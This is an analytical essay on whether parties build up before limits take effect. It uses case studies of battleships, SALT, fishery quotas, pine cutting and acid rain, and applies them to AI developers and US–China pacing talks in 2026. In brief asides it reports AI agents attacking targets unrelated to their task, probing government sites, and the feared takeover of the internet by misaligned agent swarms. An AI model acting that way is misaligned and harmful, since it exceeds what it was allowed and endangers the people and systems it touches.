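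This ratio roughly matched the existing strength of the three navies, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher, so earlier building did affect the terms. But there is little sign that the United States had built ships for the purpose of affecting them. In 1919, two years before the conference, President Wilson proposed adding more than 50 major ships. According to the U.S. Navy's history site, the American fleet would then have surpassed the British one. Rivalry with Britain is enough to explain such a plan.

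The unfinished ships were still useful in the talks. *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, from the National WWII Museum, describes Hughes's offer to scrap six battle cruisers and seven battleships that were under construction. Britain had less to offer. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, Hughes's ratio left Britain the worst off of the three powers because much of its fleet was ageing.

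Japan's battleship *Mutsu* shows what a party could gain by having built more by the date used to set the limits. Hughes's plan let each power keep one battleship built after the 1916 Battle of Jutland. Japan had *Nagato* but insisted on keeping its sister ship *Mutsu* too. It succeeded, but the other powers wanted compensation. According to an official statement printed in *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report of December 1921, the United States would finish two ships that were about 90 per cent complete and scrap two older ones. This kept the number of American ships the same but raised their tonnage from 500,650 to about 526,000. Britain, whose only modern ship was *Hood*, was allowed to build two new ones.

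Japan therefore kept a modern battleship without improving its ratio, and all three fleets ended up stronger than under the original plan. This resembles the first example of A and B, in which both improve their disagreement payoffs and the split returns to where it started. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the strength of either rival, which it thought it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of that region.

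Hughes gave the other powers almost no time to prepare, because building a battleship took years and his plan dealt with the fleets as they stood. The US Navy's General Board had wanted to let the powers keep completing ships until the American and British battle fleets reached a million tons each, twice the eventual limit. Hughes instead chose to stop construction at once, and warned the delegates that "if competition continues its regulation is impracticable".

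### Bargaining chips in the 1970s

The United States and the Soviet Union meant to begin their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks. The Nixon administration then promoted Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. It presented Safeguard as a defence for missile sites and later for cities, but also wanted leverage in the talks. People called such a weapon a bargaining chip because its owner could trade it away.

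The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site per country. The United States completed its site in North Dakota, ran it briefly and closed it because it was not cost-effective.

It is uncertain how much Safeguard contributed. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* describes two views. Some analysts think American spending on new weapons brought the Soviet Union to the table by showing commitment, and others think Safeguard was useful because the United States could give it up. These views are hard to combine, since a government ready to trade a weapon away is not very committed to keeping it. Neither view shows what the Soviet Union would have signed if Safeguard had never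 existed.

The agreement on offensive weapons, by contrast, froze the numbers of land-based and submarine-launched missiles for five years but did not cover missiles with several warheads, known as MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. Both sides also remained free to modernise their existing weapons, according to a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* reports that the U.S. Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on new weapons, including the Trident submarine, a submarine-launched cruise missile and multiple warheads, before they would approve the arms control agreements. The expected limit led to a build-up because the government had to win over its own defense officials. The bargaining models leave this out because they treat each party as a single decision-maker.

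Most of these weapons survived the talks. Cruise missiles became one of the most contentious subjects in the next round, SALT II, where negotiators had to decide how to count the bombers that carried them. Trident submarines are still in service. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history of the Nixon administration's policy, calls the administration's decision on multiple warheads a mistake. It describes a struggle between the White House and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency over whether to "stop where we are", much as Hughes had proposed in 1921.

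A freeze at current levels also gives each side a reason to add missiles during negotiations. The Soviet Union received the higher ceiling, but this does not prove that it had built missiles in order to get it. According to the OSD Historical Office, the higher ceiling offset the American lead in warheads and accuracy.

### Fishing for a quota

Many fisheries have replaced open competition with individual quotas, which allow each owner to catch a fixed share of the total. Authorities usually base these shares on past catch, partly to win the industry's support. Beder objects that this gives the largest quotas to those who fished most heavily. Countries that share a fish stock often divide the permitted catch similarly, and a whaling agreement did so as early as 1962.

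Suppose that ten boats each catch 100 tonnes a year, and that managers will divide a permanent annual quota of 800 tonnes according to catches over the next three years. If one boat raises its catch to 120 tonnes in each of those years and the others don't, it will get 94 tonnes a year instead of 80. Even if it catches the extra fish at a loss, it may profit overall because it keeps the larger quota. If all ten boats do this, each will still get 80 tonnes, but the fish stock will be smaller.

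The incentive is clear, but the evidence that fishers respond to it is weaker. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that he could not recall owners buying bigger boats to get a bigger share of a coming quota. He thought this would be too risky because they might end up with less. Lobster fishers had invested heavily, but he thought they did so to catch more right away.

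He also recalled that on Canada's west coast, the final competitive season for halibut lasted only nine days and the one for black cod only fourteen. Boats will compete this hard for a limited total catch whether or not they expect quotas.

Existing limits can also reduce the damage. The American fishery for surf clams and ocean quahogs already had annual and quarterly catch limits before it adopted individual quotas, according to the National Academies' *Sharing the Fish* (1999). If such limits are binding, a boat that fishes more to improve its catch record takes clams its competitors would have caught and adds little to the total catch.

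### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The best evidence that people rush to act before a limit applies comes from forests in North Carolina. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it illegal to harm an endangered animal, and the government interpreted this to include damaging its habitat. Landowners could still cut trees that would suit an endangered animal if none lived there yet. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests mainly in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner could keep it away by cutting the pines before they reached that age.

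Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, set out when this pays. An owner gains by cutting early if

chance of restrictions × loss if they apply > cost of cutting early

A landowner's chance of facing restrictions is the probability that woodpeckers move in, multiplied by the probability that officials find them. Under 1985 guidelines, owners had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, and estimates of the timber income lost on a 200-acre site ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. If the loss would be $100,000 and the chance of restrictions is 10 per cent, the owner gains on average by cutting early if doing so costs less than $10,000.

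Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 privately owned plots that the US Forest Service surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They measured the chance of restrictions by the number of woodpecker colonies nearby, and controlled for the age, type and value of the trees. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated probability that the owner would cut it during the period was 44.1 per cent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 per cent with 171. Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans greatly than that all of them cut slightly earlier. One owner, Ben Cone, began cutting at 40 years instead of 80.

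The effect was statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within five. They suggest that some of the closest plots may already have been under restrictions. Most places with many colonies were in the Sandhills, so other differences between regions could account for part of the result. But Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more inclined to cut. Byl (2015), in *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation*, estimated that nearby woodpeckers made owners 25 per cent more likely to cut mature pines.

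Lueck and Michael calculate that early cutting removed about 5,100 to 15,100 acres of suitable forest in six years, which could have supported 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies under ideal conditions. They could not estimate how much forest the Act had saved by restricting the use of land where woodpeckers already lived, so its overall effect on the birds is unknown.

The response seems to have weakened later. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a 2004 draft paper by Lueck and Michael, found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then, the government had proposed to halve the area of old pine that owners had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 it introduced the Safe Harbor programme. Officials count the woodpeckers on an owner's land at the start, and the owner agrees to maintain that number, according to News From The States. If more birds arrive, it reports,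 the owner may remove the trees those birds use after giving 60 days' notice. Byl found that the programme slowed the loss of habitat only modestly.

### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

The American Acid Rain Program limited emissions of sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants. President George H. W. Bush signed it into law in November 1990, but the first phase, which covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units, did not begin until January 1995. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn has argued that such a delay can raise emissions, an effect he calls the green paradox. Mine owners who expect to sell less coal later may sell more now, which lowers the price and leads power plants to burn more.

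Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested the idea with monthly records of coal deliveries. The price of coal for immediate delivery was about 9 per cent lower in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40 per cent. These changes are consistent with Sinn's argument, but the price comparison has no control group. The price was also lowest in 1990, and Bush did not sign the law until late that year, although he had announced his plan in 1989.

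The power plants in the first phase did not burn more coal overall than similar plants that faced no new limit until 2000. Those that bought more than 40 per cent of their coal for immediate delivery increased their coal use by about 14 to 17 per cent relative to the other first-phase plants. But from 1991, the coal that first-phase plants bought for immediate delivery contained about 5 to 7 per cent less sulphur. Di Maria and colleagues found no substantial evidence that the announcement had raised emissions.

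They suggest several reasons. Most of the plants already ran close to full capacity, and expanding an old plant to benefit from four years of cheap coal made little sense. Many also had long contracts that limited what they could buy elsewhere.

Another likely reason is that the program allotted emission permits based on each plant's fuel consumption in 1985–87, so burning more coal after the announcement could not earn a plant a larger allotment. The study did not test how much this mattered. The result is a counterexample to the claim that announcing a limit always increases the harm beforehand, but it provides little evidence about how parties behave when they can still increase their share.

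### What made the response strong or weak

| Case | How the limit came about | What determined each party's position | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Negotiation | Fleets in November 1921 | Most building had begun for other reasons |
| US–Soviet talks | Negotiation | Missile numbers at signing | Growth in weapons the agreement left free |
| Fisheries | Rule or negotiation | Usually past catch | Clear incentive, little direct evidence |
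| Woodpeckers | Rule | Whether birds lived on the land | More and earlier cutting |
| Acid rain | Rule | Fuel use in 1985–87 | Cleaner coal, no overall increase in use |

The baseline date seems to matter, as the theory of expected terms predicts. Power companies could not change how much coal they had burned in 1985–87, and in 1921 there was no time to build another battleship. A forest owner could still affect whether the law applied, because it applied only if woodpeckers moved in. Safe Harbor made the number of birds a fixed baseline. But an early baseline removes only the motive to gain a larger share. A mine owner who expects demand to fall has the same reason to sell coal now, whichever year the government uses to allot permits.

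Acting early also required less of forest owners than of power companies, which helps explain the difference. Someone who grew pines only for timber would normally cut them at 30 to 35 years, so an owner who cut at 50 lost no timber income. Such owners mostly gave up the pleasure of an old forest, or good hunting. Power companies would have had to expand plants that were close to retirement.

The effect of certainty is less clear. A higher chance of restrictions made forest owners more likely to cut, and doubt about future quotas may have discouraged fishers from buying bigger boats. But the acid rain limit was already law, with a fixed date, and power companies used the time to prepare for it. First-phase plants in states that required them to submit compliance plans for approval reduced the sulphur in their coal the most. Certainty may encourage a party to comply early when it needs time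 to adjust, and to use the resource early when it can finish before the deadline.

A proposed rule can be enough to make people act before it takes effect, if acting early is cheap and hard to reverse. Lueck and Michael cite a 1999 newspaper report that after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much within a few months as they normally did in a year.

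People also have more reason to act early when they can keep what they gain. A forest owner keeps the money from the timber, and a fisher may permanently keep a larger quota. Navies scrapped most of the unfinished battleships but converted a few into aircraft carriers. American negotiators gave up most of what Safeguard might have become, but the military kept Trident because the agreement did not cover it. Parties may therefore prefer to build things that the limit will probably let them keep.

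A government may also remove a limit. In July 2026, the US government announced a rule that drops habitat damage from the Endangered Species Act's definition of harm (UC Davis, *How Redefining One Word Strips the Endangered Species Act's Ability to Protect*, 2026). This ends both the habitat protection and landowners' reason to cut early, but those who cut old pines to escape the earlier rule cannot quickly replace them.

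### How far the cases apply to AI

Five cases can show that people sometimes act before a limit, but not how often they do. These five are well known partly because someone suspected a build-up, so build-ups may be less common than they suggest. They also differ in too many ways to show which of the four features matters most.

The evidence is weakest for the motive at the centre of the bargaining models, that parties build up to gain leverage in negotiations. It is much stronger for parties doing more of an activity before a limit takes effect. Only the forest and coal studies compare people who faced a coming limit with similar people who did not, and the people affected in those studies were not negotiating the rules with one another. For the two arms negotiations, historians have to infer what governments would have built without talks.

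Each of them also differs from AI:

- Battleships were large, slow to build and easy to count, and had no commercial use. Developers can train a model out of sight and sell access to it.
- In the US–Soviet talks, two governments controlled the weapons. An AI agreement might have to bind private companies as well, though they too could demand concessions in return for their support.
- Fishing fleets have records of past catches, whereas developers have no agreed measure of past risk. Records of computing power would be the closest equivalent.
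- A forest owner in North Carolina was one of thousands and had almost no influence on the law. A leading AI developer can help to shape the limit that it expects.
- Power plants had little spare capacity, and their output was useful only at the time. A model trained before a limit could remain useful for years.

Developers may resemble the forest owners most in how little they lose by acting early. The owners lost little by cutting early because the timber already had a market, and a developer with paying customers may similarly lose little by building a data centre sooner. This makes the motive for building early hard to establish, so it is also hard to show that developers are stockpiling chips in anticipation of an agreement.

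## What AI developers have said and done

Several influential writers on AI have argued that the United States should build a lead in AI before negotiating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be as decisive in war as American technology was against Iraq in 1991.

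Aschenbrenner called hopes for an early safety treaty with China "fanciful". He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by cheating. If a few months' head start in AI could settle the contest, cheating would be far more tempting. He therefore wanted the United States to offer terms only once it was clearly going to win. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

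In this plan, a lead gives the United States leverage over China and gives American developers time to slow down at a dangerous moment. Aschenbrenner thought they could slow down with a lead of two years but not with one of two months. Only the leverage depends on a deal, so he would have wanted the lead even if no deal were possible. His argument therefore does not show that expecting a deal makes anybody hurry.

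Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by keeping chips from their adversaries, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

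In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why by September 2026 he wanted to slow AI development. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

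Amodei's plan includes preserving the United States' lead in AI. He expects coordinated pacing to leave both that lead and developers' commercial advantage intact. He also supports restrictions on chip sales to China and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

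Policy advisers have stated the bargaining motive most plainly. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, based on a 2026 report by the think tank IFP, recommends extending the American lead over China to allow more time to manage risks and to increase American leverage in international negotiations. It also recommends faster work on verification technology, which would make an agreement easier to reach.

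### Why a lead may put off the rival

A state with a large lead can offer harsher terms, but its rival can refuse them. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He recommends that the United States threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would give the United States leverage without anyone training a more dangerous model, because it lowers China's disagreement payoff in the bargaining formula.

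In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Aschenbrenner had already predicted that a losing side would consider last-ditch attacks on its rival's AI programme, and he saw strong incentives for a first strike before anyone gained an irreversible lead.

His plan also has a commitment problem, because the United States' promises would be hardest to believe when it could demand the most. He thought superintelligence might allow a country to destroy its rival's nuclear forces. China would then have to rely on a promise of non-interference from a state with little to fear from breaking it.

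The model by Roussel and colleagues shows another way that a lead can discourage restraint. The next table covers the case where the leader pauses and the laggard must decide whether to pause too. It gives the value of C, the cost of a disaster relative to the value of a safe win, above which the laggard pauses. The settings are the same as in the earlier table on strategic worlds.

| Leader's advantage | Winner takes everything | Loser of a safe race gets 0.3 |
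|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The further behind the laggard is, the more severe a disaster has to be before it will pause. It will almost certainly lose if it pauses, so it gives up little by taking the risk. A believable promise to share the benefits lowers the severity needed. When the leader's advantage is 0.2, promising the loser a share of 0.3 lowers this threshold from 3.6 to 2.2. If the disaster's severity, C, is above about 4.2, the laggard follows the leader's pause however far behind it is.

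*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, applies the same model to Amodei's September essay. It places his plan in the Subversion world, where only the leader pauses, and argues that the way to leave that world is to convince the laggard that a disaster would be terrible. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. The table supports this criticism with respect to the laggard's willingness to pause. Chip controls may still help, because in Gan's model a follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up, which gives inspectors more time to discover a breach.

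Some Chinese commentators already describe Amodei's proposal as a bargaining strategy. *Targeting China's AI*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, accuses him of wanting to choke off China first and then seek conditional negotiations. An editorial does not show what the Chinese government intends, but a government that shared this view would expect to negotiate from a weaker position later and so have a reason to catch up before then.

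Other critics reject the whole strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that it is against US national security interests, regardless of its ethics. Inside the Machine's *Panda vs. Eagle* accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but favours cooperation with China, partly because nobody may be able to control AGI.

### How likely a deal looked in 2026

Developers can only prepare for a deal they think might happen. A 2023 forecast of an American-Chinese agreement on dangerous AI training runs put the chance of serious negotiations at around 40 per cent, even if political leaders and the public in both countries had become seriously worried about AI and campaigners pushed hard for an agreement. The forecast time from the rise in concern to a signed agreement was about four years, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight.

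The forecast was based on how long earlier treaties took to negotiate. Bilateral nuclear arms agreements took 3.4 years on average, while agreements on nuclear inspections in richer countries took 9.4. The weighted average across five such groups of treaties was 4.5 years. The forecast was set slightly lower because frightened governments would probably hurry.

In the main example, a 40 per cent chance of a deal would leave only a weak bargaining motive, with each developer building 0.736 instead of 0.727, just over 1 per cent more. If leaders' concern had risen enough in the summer of 2026, a deal would be signed around 2030 on the central estimate, but Amodei feared that a misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

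In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the American government, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, to seek international coordination and develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. More than 1,200 had signed the statement when The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described it, and IFP later counted over 1,300. The signatories evidently wanted a deal to become possible, but we cannot infer from this how likely they thought a deal was.

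President Trump opposed a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Later that month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary arrangement with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord does not divide computing power or set a speed limit, so a company gains nothing under it by owning more chips.

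Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) cites Reuters sources who expected the United States and China to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after the meeting, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare guidelines and verification methods.

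In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. His new proposals were for legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits for self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. He still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

A limit on the speed of self-improvement would also be hard to verify. Amodei had offered SALT as a model, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering users' questions. Developers in late 2026 therefore had reason to expect more rules and more talks, but much less reason to expect a binding limit between states soon.

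### Spending and restraint

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). xAI raised another $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

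Companies were already spending on this scale before any of the announcements of September 2026, so demand for computing power and competition can explain most of the spending. There could still be a smaller bargaining effect. If the prospect of a deal raised investment by 3 per cent, as in the main example, that would add around $20 billion, which would be very hard to detect within a rise of more than $300 billion.

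During the same year, some developers held back without a binding agreement. OpenAI (2026) says in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company paused training of its latest models again in September. Anthropic (2026) announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

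These pauses came after the companies' own systems had behaved dangerously. They show that a developer may slow down when it sees a danger in its own work, even though rivals are free to continue. They are weaker evidence of how bargaining affects a developer's decisions, because a company that stops training for a few weeks keeps its chips and data centres and loses little of its position in later talks. It may also pause because it fears lawsuits, regulators or further damage to its reputation.

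Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its promise to pause. Its earlier policy committed it to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the February 2026 version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Transformer, 2026, *The end of voluntary pauses*). If two nearly equal companies both followed such a policy, neither would be obliged to stop, however worried they were.

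Commercial competition could easily explain this change, because a company that pauses while level with its rivals may lose its customers. A company might also make this change to protect its position for talks. The rule alone cannot show which reason mattered.

### Reactions to rules that nobody negotiated

Companies also prepare for limits that governments impose. *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (Financial Times, August 2023) reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were buying chips partly because they feared new American export controls. The orders included about 100,000 A800 processors, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing controls. In October, the United States banned sales of the A800 to China.

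These purchases were deadline use, like cutting pines before the woodpeckers arrive. The buyers bought chips that they could use and might soon be unable to get. They were not negotiating the rule with Washington, and a larger stock of chips would not get them a milder one.

The same stockpile could help in a negotiation, though. Salib's approach might involve the United States threatening to cut off supplies unless China accepted a pacing deal. China would have less to fear from that threat if it had several years' worth of chips. Expecting a threat to restrict trade could therefore lead a country to stockpile chips.

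The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer could gain up to two years by releasing a model shortly before the rules took effect.

The EU AI Act gave developers extra time to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, which suggests that it did not value the extra time much. One release cannot show how the industry responded, and other companies may have hurried. The Act mostly requires documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment. A ban on large training runs would give developers a far stronger reason to finish early.

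### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Commercial competition explains most of developers' visible conduct without reference to an expected safety agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf's objection to companies policing themselves does not depend on doubting that Amodei's concern is genuine. A limit that preserves current positions would benefit the leading company, which may favour it for safety, profit or both.

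Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a public share offering, and Karpf cites its claim of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A company that makes such claims has to show shareholders that it can grow, so it may build data centres it does not immediately need, even if it expects no negotiation.

Security is a further motive, especially toward China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also said Anthropic refuses to serve any company, in any country, that is majority-owned by firms based in China. Short-term profit does not easily explain turning away paying customers. The refusal fits a concern about military power, but it would also fit an attempt to weaken China before talks.

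In his November essay, Amodei gives another reason to be ahead, which is that a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, though he admits that its lead also accelerates the field. Anthropic makes a related argument that countries at the frontier will shape the rules and norms for AI. This reasoning is close to the bargaining motive, since a developer would be seeking capability to influence later limits. However, the developer could gain that influence by setting an example or a technical standard, without threatening to let talks fail.

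These explanations also apply to companies that ask for regulation while spending heavily. Bueno de Mesquita, one of the economists behind the AGI race model, told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company can therefore want everyone to slow down but refuse to slow down alone. Doing both does not prove that a company's request for regulation is insincere or that it is spending in order to bargain.

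In his model, one firm can also start the slowdown. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators was a small test of this idea, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators mainly make a company's conduct visible, and a company gives up much less by matching that promise than by matching a cut in training.

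### What would reveal a bargaining motive

The clearest evidence would be spending on assets that are valuable mainly because they would get a company better terms in a deal. Suppose a data centre costs 10. If customers will pay 12 to use it, a company will build it whatever it expects from negotiations. If they will pay only 9, the company needs another reason to build, and an expected gain of more than 1 from the negotiations would be enough. Profitable data centres are therefore very weak evidence. An investigator would have to look for idle chips, or for capacity that even optimistic forecasts of demand cannot justify.

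Unprofitable capacity would still not be proof, because a company may have built it after misjudging demand or to impress investors. The next step would be to see what makes the company change its spending.

| Motive | What should change spending | Who has to notice the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The chance and likely terms of a deal | Negotiating partners |
| Commercial competition | Customers' demand and rivals' products | Customers, if anyone |
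| Investor pressure | Share sales and the cost of capital | Investors |
| Security | Rivals' military and technical progress | Often nobody |

News of a likely deal might also raise spending for commercial reasons, since a cap on training would make existing data centres scarcer. To distinguish this motive from building for leverage in the negotiations, an investigator could compare how developers respond to a limit they will negotiate with how they respond to an equally strict one that a government will impose. Companies that build because of scarcity should respond to both, while those that build for leverage should respond only to the negotiated limit, unless they think their size would help them lobby the government.

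Negotiators could provide another test by announcing that each party's training allowance would depend on the computing power it owned at a date already past. Companies that had been building to get a larger allowance would then cancel their least profitable projects, while those building to serve customers would carry on. A company that wanted to be better off if the talks failed might also carry on, so this test would detect only one form of the bargaining motive.

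The events of September 2026 are poorly suited to such comparisons. Within a few weeks, Amodei published his plan, OpenAI paused training, the White House announced its accord, and the United States and China agreed to talk. Any of these could have caused a change in spending after that month. Data centres also take so long to plan and build that construction in late 2026 mostly reflects earlier decisions.

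Internal documents could be more informative than dates. A board paper showing that a company valued extra chips for their effect on its future allowance would be direct evidence. So would a government plan in which officials justified a training run by the concessions it might bring. The IFP recommendation comes closest among these public sources, but IFP is advising the American government and does not run an AI company. None of the companies' statements or spending described here shows that a developer built more because it expected an agreement.
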